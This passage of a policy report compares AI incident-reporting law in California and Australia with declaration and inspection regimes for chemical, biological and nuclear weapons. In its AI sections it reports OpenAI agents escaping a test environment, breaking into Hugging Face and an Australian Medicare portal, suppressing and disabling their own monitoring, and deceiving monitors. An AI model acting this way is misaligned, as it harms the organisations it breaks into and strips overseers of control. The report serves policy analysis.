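SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that these companies' strongest models probably exceed. As the definition is worded, an early version of a model may fall outside the law if its training has not yet passed the threshold, which could matter for incidents involving experimental models.

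Even for models above SB 53's threshold, three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. There is no sign that anyone died or was injured in any of the five cases. OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents in July, but SB 53 did not require a report for loss of control alone.

It is a little less clear whether the break-ins fit the category for harm from a catastrophic risk. The law's list of conduct includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, but no known harm comes near the law's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. California could argue that a real attack by uncontrolled agents is the beginning of such a risk, so any harm it causes should count. This reading would make the two thresholds almost irrelevant, and a court would probably reject it.

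The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows an increased catastrophic risk. In Counsel Stack's copy of the law, this category excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". That exception seems not to apply to the Hugging Face attack, even though the attack began in an evaluation, because OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and "this behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer.

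It is harder to judge whether the agents deceived OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes the company as saying that capable agents could now work around technical controls and collaborate through unapproved channels. An agent can get around a control without deceiving anyone, but California alleges that OpenAI's models also conceal their misbehaviour and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. If that happened during the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI probably had to report it, since an attack by hundreds of agents is reasonable evidence of increased risk.

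A less famous incident fits the category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. Because the agents were working inside the company, OpenAI would have difficulty invoking the exception for evaluations. It is unclear whether the agents used deception and whether the incident materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

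| Case | Was a report required under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Arguable, if the agents deceived OpenAI |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | Probably not, on the known facts |
| Anthropic and three organisations | Probably not, on the known facts |
| Google | Probably not, on the known facts |
| Meta | Too little is known |
| OpenAI's internal agents and their monitors | Arguable, and stronger than the Hugging Face case |

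No report to California's Office of Emergency Services about any of these incidents appears to be public, but the state keeps such reports confidential, so some may have been filed. OpenAI gave the state's Attorney General redacted copies of a few dozen external communications about security incidents, and a report to the office could be among them. The office's first yearly summary may include the number of reports it has reviewed, but it is unlikely to show whether OpenAI filed one.

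### Whether the companies would have met the deadlines

If the law had covered every break-in, whatever the harm, the deadlines would have run from the day each company discovered the incident. That day is not established for most of these cases, but counting back from the disclosure date gives the earliest discovery date that would have put the company on time.

| Disclosure | On time under California's 15 days if the company discovered the incident on or after | On time under a 72-hour rule if on or after |
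|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on Hugging Face, 21 July | 6 July (OpenAI's stated date is 20 July) | 18 July (OpenAI's stated date is 20 July) |
| OpenAI on the Medicare portal, 10 September | 26 August | 7 September |
| Anthropic, 30 July | 15 July | 27 July |
| Google, 1 September at the earliest | 17 August | 29 August |

The table compares only how quickly companies disclosed, because New York's 72-hour rule did not yet apply in 2026 and a public announcement is not the same as a report to the state. By its own account of when it learned, OpenAI would have met both deadlines for the Hugging Face break-in. If it had confirmed on 20 July that its agents were responsible, the 72-hour rule would have given it until 23 July.

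California alleges in its complaint that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. If a clear sign had appeared on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a 72-hour rule that started with reasonable belief would have required a report by 30 June, eleven days before the agents reached Hugging Face. California's 15-day rule would have required one by 12 July, in the middle of the attack. If nobody at OpenAI had read the sign, it is unclear whether either period would have started.

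The complaint helps narrow down when OpenAI discovered the Medicare portal break-in. The state alleges that OpenAI and third parties identified other incidents after the Hugging Face attack, including access to foreign government databases with sensitive health information, which is apparently the Australian case. If so, OpenAI discovered it between mid-July and 10 September, a period of about 59 days, and met the 15-day deadline only if it did so in roughly the last quarter of that period. The government called the disclosure inadequate.

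Google's position is worse, at least on the published dates. If it knew the result of its May test before mid-August, it would have missed either deadline. It also spoke publicly only after the press had reported on the test.

### What OpenAI asked for and what it promised

In August OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it called the law an important foundation but wanted it to require companies to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. By these OpenAI meant behaviour that might get past another organisation's defences and put that organisation's private data at risk. It also wanted stronger protection against models that circumvent a company's internal security.

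This would improve on the present definitions. It does not require death or injury, and it would cover the Hugging Face attack and probably the Australian one. It would also address the weakness in a deadline that runs from discovery, because a company that has to monitor its tests will find more. But the passages quoted from the post include only a duty to monitor, not a duty to tell the state what the monitoring finds. Without that second duty, officials would still depend on the company choosing to disclose.

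OpenAI's request is a smaller change of position than Engadget suggests. Engadget calls it a surprising reversal because OpenAI opposed the bill in 2024, but the bill before California's legislature that year was SB 1047, a stricter proposal that Governor Newsom vetoed. OpenAI also had its own reasons to ask, since a legal duty would bind its competitors too and the company hinted that state laws could become the blueprint for a national standard.

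On 4 September the lawmakers who wrote the state laws, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, asked the leading developers to negotiate an industry safety pact with third-party verification (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). They said the pact should not replace legislation, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

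On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents of this kind. According to Reuters, the company said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". That promise goes further than SB 53, which lets developers decide not to report incidents of uncertain significance. The framework appeared 57 days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face and six days after the Australian government learned of the access to its website.

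OpenAI has since published unflattering findings, which counts in the framework's favour. The report on agents that could disable their own monitoring came a few weeks later, and in November the company published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. But OpenAI can still rewrite or abandon the framework, and outsiders cannot tell how many incidents it has considered and not disclosed. The promise would be harder to drop if OpenAI included it in the frontier AI framework that SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow.

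### California's suit and the figure of 80 incidents

In August, a coalition of 15 states called on OpenAI to be more transparent about the Hugging Face attack, and the European Commission sent requests for information to AI developers. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The Attorney General can use a subpoena to legally demand information that a company has not volunteered, which the Office of Emergency Services cannot do under SB 53.

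On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters calls it the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. It has two legal grounds:

- California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models and let agents access other organisations' systems without permission.
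- Public nuisance, a doctrine about conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing puts anyone with a connected computer at risk.

The complaint does not cite SB 53 on its title page or mention it in its introduction. This fits the view that the break-ins mostly fell outside the law's definitions, but the state may instead have preferred the remedies that older laws offer. The state wants a court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53 could still enter the case later, because the Unfair Competition Law also covers practices that are unlawful under other statutes.

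California is seeking a modest fine of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation proved at trial, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named companies, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people a statement misled.

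In its complaint, California alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta shortened this to "80 known incidents" in his public statement, which sounds like 80 attacks. As IBTimes UK notes, nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. A loss of control could be anything from an agent opening a prohibited web page to the attack on Hugging Face, and the state has not published a breakdown.

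California alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted communications, which described selected incidents in general terms. OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since July and would continue to work constructively with the Attorney General. He had said earlier that it had also notified the affected organisations. No court has ruled on these claims.

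OpenAI's count of more than 80 incidents is the best available evidence of how much voluntary disclosure leaves out. When a state official learned of the count, only a handful of the company's incidents were publicly known. Some of the rest were doubtless too minor to announce, but OpenAI alone decided which ones, and nobody outside the company can say how many there were.

The known cases are also a poor sample for measuring delay, because the table includes only incidents that somebody has disclosed. If another company's agents broke into a hospital's computers in June and nobody has noticed yet, that delay is already longer than the Australian one, but it isn't counted in any average. The true delays are therefore probably longer than those in the table, by an unknown amount.

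The known incidents are not enough to rank the companies. OpenAI has the most, but its incidents were also more likely to become public because a victim noticed, a state issued subpoenas and 15 attorneys general asked questions. A developer with no known incidents may contain its agents well, monitor them badly or choose not to disclose what it finds.

### Australia's plan for mandatory notification

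On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would legislate protections for all "frontier AI" companies that wish to operate in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists six proposed duties, including rapidly notifying the government of incidents, maintaining security controls, having models independently evaluated and publishing safety frameworks. A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise.

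The same day, the government published the 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare incident, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and accepted them all. Officials are to consider mandatory AI safety reports with fixed deadlines, covering misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as well as cyber incidents caused by agents. They are also to explore protections for people and companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. California's legislators dropped categories of incident without actual harm from SB 53 before it passed. Australia has reason to include such incidents in its rules, since its government was the victim in a case with no known injury.

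It is still unresolved what the government may do with a report. In October, a parliamentary committee on AI recommended that Australia expand its "limited use protections", which restrict how officials can use information against the company that voluntarily disclosed it. The review made a similar recommendation, but the 10 November announcement did not mention the idea.

California's suit shows why companies will want protection for what they report. OpenAI told the Attorney General how often it had lost control of its agents, and the number appeared in the fifth paragraph of the complaint against it. Lawyers for other developers may well advise them to count less carefully or say less. But if a company could make any fact unusable against it by reporting it first, it could easily avoid penalties. The protections make most sense for near misses and prompt reports, and least sense for facts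 a company discloses only when an investigator demands them.

The government published no draft legislation with the announcement. It has not defined a frontier AI company, a notifiable incident or "rapidly", and has not said when the requirement will take effect, whether it will use a compute threshold or which event starts the reporting period. If the period starts at discovery, as it does in California, a developer in OpenAI's position could report on time and Australia could still not hear about a June break-in until September. The committee's full report was due by 30 November.

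## Chemical and biological weapons: declarations with and without inspectors

Australia's government relied on a disclosure to learn of the Medicare break-in. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, addresses this weakness by giving the body that receives declarations its own inspectors. A declaration is a state's formal statement, under a treaty or safeguards agreement, of what it holds, makes or plans. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has yearly reports but no inspectors. States have hidden weapons under both treaties.

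### What a state declares when it joins

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague receives their declarations and employs the inspectors. Under Article III of the treaty, which OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* gives in full, a new member has 30 days to declare:

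- whether it has any chemical weapons and, if so, exactly where they are and how much there is;
- every facility for making them that it has had since 1 January 1946, including closed ones;
- any chemical weapons, or equipment for producing them, that it has sent or received since that date;
- laboratories and test sites that it has used mainly to develop them;
- its general plan for destroying the weapons and the facilities.

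A state with no chemical weapons must also file a declaration, so the OPCW can see at once when one is missing. States may leave out weapons they buried before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985.

As soon as a state declares its weapons, it must let inspectors compare them with the declaration. After that, it may move them only to a destruction facility. If it later finds more, it must report those too.

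### How a factory's figures reach The Hague

Many chemicals used in weapons also have ordinary uses, so the treaty covers civilian industry too. It lists the chemicals of most concern in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains the weapons themselves, such as sarin, and close precursors with little other use. A member may hold at most one tonne of these in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and companies make many Schedule 3 chemicals in very large quantities.

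| Chemicals | Example | Yearly amount above which a state must declare the site or plant | Yearly amount above which it is open to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard agent | 100 g for research or medicine, any amount for protective work | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, part A, starred | BZ, which incapacitates people | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, rest of part A | Amiton, a former pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
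| Schedule 2, part B | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other unlisted organic chemicals | | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The declaration threshold for Schedule 2 chemicals is one-tenth of the inspection threshold, according to UK government guidance to companies (2025). The OPCW therefore knows about many sites that it does not routinely inspect, and can see when one of them is growing. Like a compute threshold, the tonnage is used only to identify what deserves a closer look.

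A company sends its figures to its own government. Every member must set up a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW, and make violations of the treaty a crime under its own law. In India, according to Indian Kanoon's copy of the national act, the authority collects the data and checks it for accuracy, consistency and completeness, and companies handling relevant chemicals have to register. A government can use its police powers to catch a company that lies to it, but this doesn't help the OPCW when the government itself is hiding the weapons.

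Suppose a British company plans to make 4 tonnes of thiodiglycol next year. Thiodiglycol is one chemical step from mustard agent, and 4 tonnes is above the 1-tonne declaration threshold, so Britain must declare the planned production to the OPCW by 2 November. If the company decides in March to make another 8 tonnes, starting on 1 April, Britain must declare the addition by 27 March. The planned total is then 12 tonnes, above the 10-tonne inspection threshold, so inspectors may visit the site. By the end of the following March, Britain must also declare how much the site actually made.

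The rules for Schedule 1 are stricter. A state must give the OPCW 180 days' notice before a new facility starts work. When one member sends a Schedule 1 chemical to another, both must normally notify the OPCW at least 30 days in advance.

The OPCW can check trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals without inspectors by comparing the yearly totals that importing and exporting countries each declare. The totals often disagree for innocent reasons. According to the WTO, OPCW members agreed on common meanings of "import" and "export" in 2008 to reduce the mismatches, and OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) includes guidance on resolving them. The comparison can't detect a chemical that never crosses a border, or a shipment that both governments conceal.

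The public sees little of this, but any member can ask for the list of declared plants with their addresses and main activities. A rival government can then compare the list with its own intelligence.

### Routine and challenge inspections

The OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a Schedule 2 site. Inspectors can stay for up to 96 hours, examine records and take samples to check for undeclared chemicals. At Schedule 3 sites and plants making unlisted chemicals, the OPCW gives at least 120 hours' notice and inspectors can stay for up to 24 hours.

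For these two larger groups, the OPCW chooses sites by a weighted random draw. Each year, it may inspect no more than 20 sites in any one country, or three plus 5 per cent of the country's declared sites if that is lower. A country with 100 sites can therefore receive at most eight inspections a year. A country with 1,000 sites can receive at most 20, or one visit per site every 50 years on average. Such infrequent inspections may still discourage companies from lying.

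A more basic limit is that routine inspections start from sites a state has declared. For undeclared sites, the treaty provides challenge inspections, in which any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory. The OPCW must notify the inspected state at least 12 hours before the team arrives at the border or airport. The state can shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it may not refuse the inspection.

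The visit goes ahead unless the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, stops it within 12 hours. Stopping it requires at least 31 members to agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

This is a strong power on paper, but governments have reasons to hesitate. The request must include the information behind the suspicion, which might expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. An accuser whose suspicion proves wrong is embarrassed, and the council can consider making it pay some of the costs if it abused the right. A milder option is to request an explanation, which the other state must provide within ten days.

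### Libya's hidden mustard agent

Libya joined the convention in early 2004 under Muammar Gaddafi and declared mustard agent, precursor chemicals and more than 3,500 unfilled aerial bombs. According to the OPCW (2011), it destroyed the bombs soon after joining and demolished or converted its declared production facilities. By February 2011 it had also destroyed 13.5 tonnes of mustard agent, or 55 per cent of the declared amount, so the original declaration was about 24.5 tonnes. The destruction plant then broke down, at about the time the uprising against Gaddafi began.

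On 1 November 2011, Libya's transitional government told the OPCW that it had found more chemical weapons. The formal update to the 2004 declaration had arrived by 28 November, according to Arms Control Association's *OPCW Prepares for More Libya Inspections*. An Indian analysis, IDSA's *2011 Libyan Disclosures*, described two undeclared sites and several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent. After inspectors visited Libya in January 2012 to check, the OPCW reported that the newly declared mustard agent was not loaded into munitions, although the inspectors also identified artillery shells as chemical weapons. Two years later, OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Category 1 Chemical Weapons* described the newly found munitions as loaded.

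The Arms Control Association's *Libya Finishes Destroying Mustard Agent* gives Libya's total for Category 1, the convention's most serious class of chemical weapon, as 26.3 tonnes after the new declaration. This suggests that Gaddafi had left out between one and two tonnes, less than a tenth of the total. But he had declared bulk agent and empty bombs, while the concealed stock, on most accounts, included filled munitions that an army could fire at short notice. The omission therefore had more military importance than its tonnage implies.

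The change of government exposed the gap. OPCW inspectors had been checking Libya's declared stock for more than seven years, and nothing in the published accounts suggests they suspected an undeclared one. Another member state could have requested a challenge inspection, but only if it had known where to look.

### Syria's declaration from 2013 to 2026

In Syria, the OPCW did suspect that the declaration was incomplete, but could not resolve the matter. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed more than a thousand people in Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 26 locations. An international operation removed the chemicals in 2014 and then destroyed them.

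The OPCW set up a special team to check Syria's declaration. The team questioned Syrian officials, took samples and compared the results with what Syria had written. Syria sent further declarations, but these did not settle the matter. There were 25 rounds of consultations, the last after a gap of more than two and a half years in which Syria had not allowed any. In December 2023, a senior official told the UN Security Council that the OPCW's staff still held that the declaration could not be considered "accurate and complete". At the same meeting, Russia's delegate said that Syria had fully met its obligations.

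The attacks were further evidence. OPCW investigators found that Assad's forces had used sarin and chlorine as weapons, in some cases after the declared stockpile had left the country. In 2021 the member states suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had punished a member this way, according to AP (2026). The suspension did not persuade Assad to open his stores.

Inspectors gained proper access only after Assad fell in December 2024. By January 2026 they had visited 23 sites, and the OPCW had information on more than 100 suspected sites beyond the 26 declared, according to the UN's *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. In May the OPCW found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reported that Syria's representative counted more than 70, along with ingredients for sarin.

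In June 2026 the new government submitted three amendments to the declaration it had inherited. The amendments added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions, the foreign minister said in Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Syria regained its vote on 9 July. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first in Syria since 2014. The bombs were empty, as Defence24 points out, so destroying them mattered more for cooperation than for safety.

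Defence24 reported in September that Syria had resolved seven of the 26 questions the OPCW had raised about its declaration since 2014. The 19 still open may involve substantial quantities of chemical agents and munitions. In early November an OPCW team identified what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to SANA, Syria's state news agency. Land mines slow the search, as do missing records, some of which Assad's officials destroyed.

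The OPCW has overseen the destruction of every stockpile that its members declared, as the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* noted in 2025. But the UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* repeated Britain's accusation that Russia used a Novichok nerve agent on British soil in 2018, which Russia denies. If the accusation is true, Russia kept or made a weapon that its declarations did not cover.

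### The biological treaty's yearly reports

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, make, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, and requires them to destroy or convert any they have, according to a UN background paper (2025). The treaty created no counterpart to the OPCW. At later review conferences, members agreed to exchange yearly reports called confidence-building measures, which began in 1987. The reports cover high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine plants and any past weapons programmes.

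Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, call the reports a promising tool but say that few states take part, the reports may be incomplete or inaccurate, and hardly anyone analyses them. For most of the scheme's history, fewer than half of the members have filed in a given year, though roughly half did in the early 2020s. Members who file nothing face no penalty. Outsiders can't read every report that is filed, since UNODA's *CBM statistics* (2024), the UN disarmament office's page on the reports, links only to those that states have agreed to make public.

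The Soviet Union committed the largest known violation. It was one of the three governments that keep the treaty's official copies, yet it expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. Thousands of people worked on the programme, many of them in Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. The reports the Soviet Union filed from 1987 did not disclose the programme.

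Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, exposed the programme when he defected to Britain in 1989. In January 1991, American and British experts visited four of the sites and left convinced that the research was for weapons. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

The yearly reports are only partly to blame for this failure, because they did not begin until 1987, after most of the programme's life had passed. Before then, the Soviet Union could break its promise without having to file a false report. Its later filings still show that a state risks little by reporting falsely when nobody has the job of checking.

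Members have tried for decades to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. A working group on the subject ended its seventh session in December 2025 without adopting a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and its chair scheduled another session for February 2026.

### Whether inspectors explain the difference

Inspectors clearly help verify the weapons and plants that a state declares. They confirmed the destruction of Libya's mustard agent and could count Syria's bombs. They also help to some extent in detecting omissions. The OPCW compared specific statements in Assad's declaration with samples and interviews, which raised 26 questions that his government could not resolve. The biological treaty does not task any organisation with asking such questions, so a doubtful report may go unread.

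Biological weapons are easier to hide than chemical ones, so inspectors might not have caught the Soviet programme, and their absence may not explain why the biological treaty has the worse record. A useful stock of mustard agent weighs tonnes and needs precursors that companies must declare. A biological programme can begin with a small culture and grow more when needed, in the same kind of equipment that makes vaccines, and its staff can destroy the evidence quickly. The difficulty of detecting violations is also one reason governments found it harder to agree on inspections for biological weapons.

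The visits of 1991 are inconclusive. Experts inside the Soviet institutes recognised what they saw, which suggests that inspection can work in biology, but Pasechnik had told them where to go. The sample is also small and skewed, since it contains only programmes that somebody exposed.

Hidden weapons in Libya and Syria came to light when new governments wanted to reveal them, and the Soviet program began to be exposed through a defector. None of these discoveries depended on a challenge inspection. Inspectors have mostly relied on somebody inside the country to point them to undeclared sites.

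## Nuclear safeguards: when a state must declare a new facility

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Like the chemical inspectors in Libya and Syria, it starts from governments' declarations, which have sometimes been incomplete. In the early 1990s its member states addressed part of this problem by requiring earlier declaration of new nuclear plants. States previously had to declare a plant about six months before uranium or plutonium arrived there. They must now do so as soon as they decide to build it.

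### What a state has to declare

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires its members without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Safeguards are the agency's accounting checks and inspections. The agreements follow a model, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Under the model, a state accepts safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" under its control. Source material is mainly natural uranium. Special fissionable material is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, which contains more than the natural share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

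The state first sends an initial report listing the amount and location of all its nuclear material, then reports any changes. Inspectors weigh and sample the material to check whether it matches the state's records.

The state also has to supply design information for each facility, covering its purpose, location, capacity and layout, the route nuclear material takes through it, and how the operator measures that material. Inspectors use this to decide where to put cameras and seals. They also visit to check that the building matches the drawings.

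The governments that negotiated the model safeguards agreement worried about industrial secrets, so the IAEA may require only "the minimum amount of information and data" it needs to do its job. A state can also ask inspectors to read its most sensitive drawings on the state's premises.

### Moving the deadline to the decision to build

The model agreement leaves the deadline for declaring a new facility to Code 3.1 of a technical annex, the Subsidiary Arrangements. The 1976 version required states to submit design information "normally not later than 180 days" before the facility was first due to receive nuclear material. This made sense if the agency's only job was to account for material, since there is none to count before the first delivery and six months is long enough to plan inspections.

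After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had a large secret uranium enrichment programme, even though it had a safeguards agreement and its declared sites had been regularly inspected. The discovery changed the agency's view of its job. Some of the plants were still under construction, and under the 180-day rule a state could spend years and a great deal of money on such a plant without having to declare it.

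In February 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors, a committee of 35 member states, called on states to accept an earlier deadline. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the revised code requires a state to submit design information as soon as it decides to build a facility or to authorise its construction, whichever is earlier. The state must then send fuller information as the design develops, through construction and up to the start of operation.

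Suppose a government decides in January 2027 to build an enrichment plant and expects the first uranium to arrive on 1 July 2032. The design information is due by 3 January 2032 under the 1976 version, but in January 2027 under the revised version. If another country's satellite photographs the half-built, undeclared plant in 2029, the government could claim under the 1976 version that it had always meant to declare the plant on time, and nobody could prove otherwise. Under the revised version, it would already have been in breach for two years, regardless of its intentions.

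Under the revised deadline, an undeclared construction site is evidence of a violation as soon as somebody notices it, while the plant is still years from producing anything and governments have time to respond. The deadline does not itself reveal hidden sites. Honest states also benefit, because inspectors can look at pipes and vessels before concrete and radiation make them hard to reach.

The rule's weak point is that only the government knows when it decided to build. The EU's duty to notify before training has the same weakness, because the developer knows best when it planned a run. In the nuclear case, though, a government cannot plausibly claim that it decided after construction began.

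### Iran's return to the 180-day rule

Iran benefited from the old rule for longer than almost any other state. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran had not yet accepted the revised code, so it could argue that the deadline for declaring the plant had not arrived. It accepted the code in 2003.

Four years after accepting the revised notification rule, Iran tried to withdraw from it. On 24 March 2007 the UN Security Council adopted new sanctions over Iran's refusal to stop enriching uranium. The next day a government spokesman said the sanctions had forced Iran to suspend part of its work with the IAEA, as World Nuclear News' *Iran defiant as UN imposes further sanctions* reported. On 29 March Iran told the agency that it would go back to the 1976 version of the rule because its parliament had never ratified the revised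 one.

The IAEA asked Iran the following day to reconsider. It stated in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007) that, under Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement, neither side can change agreed Subsidiary Arrangements alone, and that the agreement contains no mechanism for suspending them.

Iran also used the old deadline to keep inspectors away from a reactor it was building at Arak. It argued that the reactor was so far from receiving nuclear material that inspectors had no reason to check the design. The IAEA replied that Code 3.1 only sets the deadline for a state to send design information, and that inspectors may verify that information at any stage of construction. Meanwhile, the agency had to follow the work at Arak through satellite images.

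The agency has the better legal case. Iran had agreed to the revised code and had sent information under it for some time, and a deadline that a state could cancel when it became inconvenient would be of little use. Iran's point about ratification would be stronger if Iran had raised it in 2003. But the agency had no way to enforce the rule. It can report a state to its Board, which can report the state to the Security Council. The Security Council had already imposed sanctions, the usual penalty, and Iran had suspended the code in response to them.

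### Fordow

The dispute became practical in 2009, when Iran told the IAEA in a letter of 21 September that it had decided to build a second enrichment plant to protect its nuclear work from attack (quoted in IAEA, 2009). Four days later the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran had been building the plant in secret. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* places it at Fordow, about 20 km north of Qom. The timing of the letter suggests Iran had learned that others knew of the site.

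Inspectors visited a month later and found construction well advanced. Elbaradei told the Board in *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed Elbaradei* that the plant had space for about 3,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes. Iran planned to start operating it in 2011.

Iran's letter was early or late depending on which version of Code 3.1 applied. If the first uranium had been due to arrive on 1 January 2011, the 1976 version would have required design information by 5 July 2010, so the letter was more than nine months early. Under the revised version, it was at least 20 months late, based on Iran's statement that it decided to build the facility in the second half of 2007.

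Iran's date for the decision is convenient because it falls just after Iran announced that it had suspended the revised code. According to Iran Watch, construction began between 2002 and 2004 and resumed in 2006. If so, the plant was under way while Iran itself accepted that the revised code applied, and the legal dispute about the suspension hardly matters. The agency did not need to settle the earlier date. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* quotes its finding that Iran had failed to meet its obligations even if the decision dated from 2007. The Board took the same view in a resolution that the United Nations (2009) circulated.

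The revised code thus worked as intended in one respect. Governments could call Fordow a violation in 2009, before it had enriched any uranium, whereas in 2002 it had been arguable whether Natanz was one. The code did not reveal the plant at Fordow, which foreign intelligence services appear to have discovered.

A state has to keep its design information up to date as well as send it on time. Once Iran had declared Fordow, IAEA inspectors could visit it regularly. Years later they found that Iran had changed how it connected the centrifuges used there to make highly enriched uranium, without informing the agency first. In a report quoted by Crisis Group, the IAEA called this inconsistent with Iran's obligations, and it increased its inspections. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation called the report incorrect.

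### North Korea's 1992 declaration

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. Its initial report, in May of that year, included about 90 grams of plutonium. North Korea said it had extracted this in a single operation in 1990, from damaged fuel rods at its nuclear centre in Yongbyon. The declared amount was far too little for a bomb, which takes several kilograms.

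Inspectors visited the plant where the extraction had taken place and wiped surfaces inside it to collect traces of plutonium. They could work out when North Korea had extracted it. Reactor plutonium includes some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Extraction removes the americium, so the count begins again from zero. If t is the number of years since extraction, the ratio R of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is approximately

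R = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 in separated plutonium is about 5 per cent one year after extraction, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. If North Korea had extracted plutonium only once, all the traces should have given the same age. Instead, their ages indicated operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The waste also did not match the declared plutonium, although the two should have matched if they had come from the same fuel.

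The samples showed that North Korea had extracted plutonium more often than it had declared, but not how much it had extracted. American intelligence agencies estimated that the total might be enough for one or two bombs. Measuring the waste would have helped to establish the total, and American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites near Yongbyon that looked like waste stores. North Korea said they were military sites unconnected to its nuclear work.

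In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites. The model agreement allows this when routine inspections and the state's own information are not enough. The Board, which had seen the American photographs, supported him. On 12 March North Korea announced it was leaving the NPT. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions.

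North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The agreement put off the question of its past production, which the inspectors never resolved. The agreement collapsed in 2002, North Korea left the treaty the next year, and it tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

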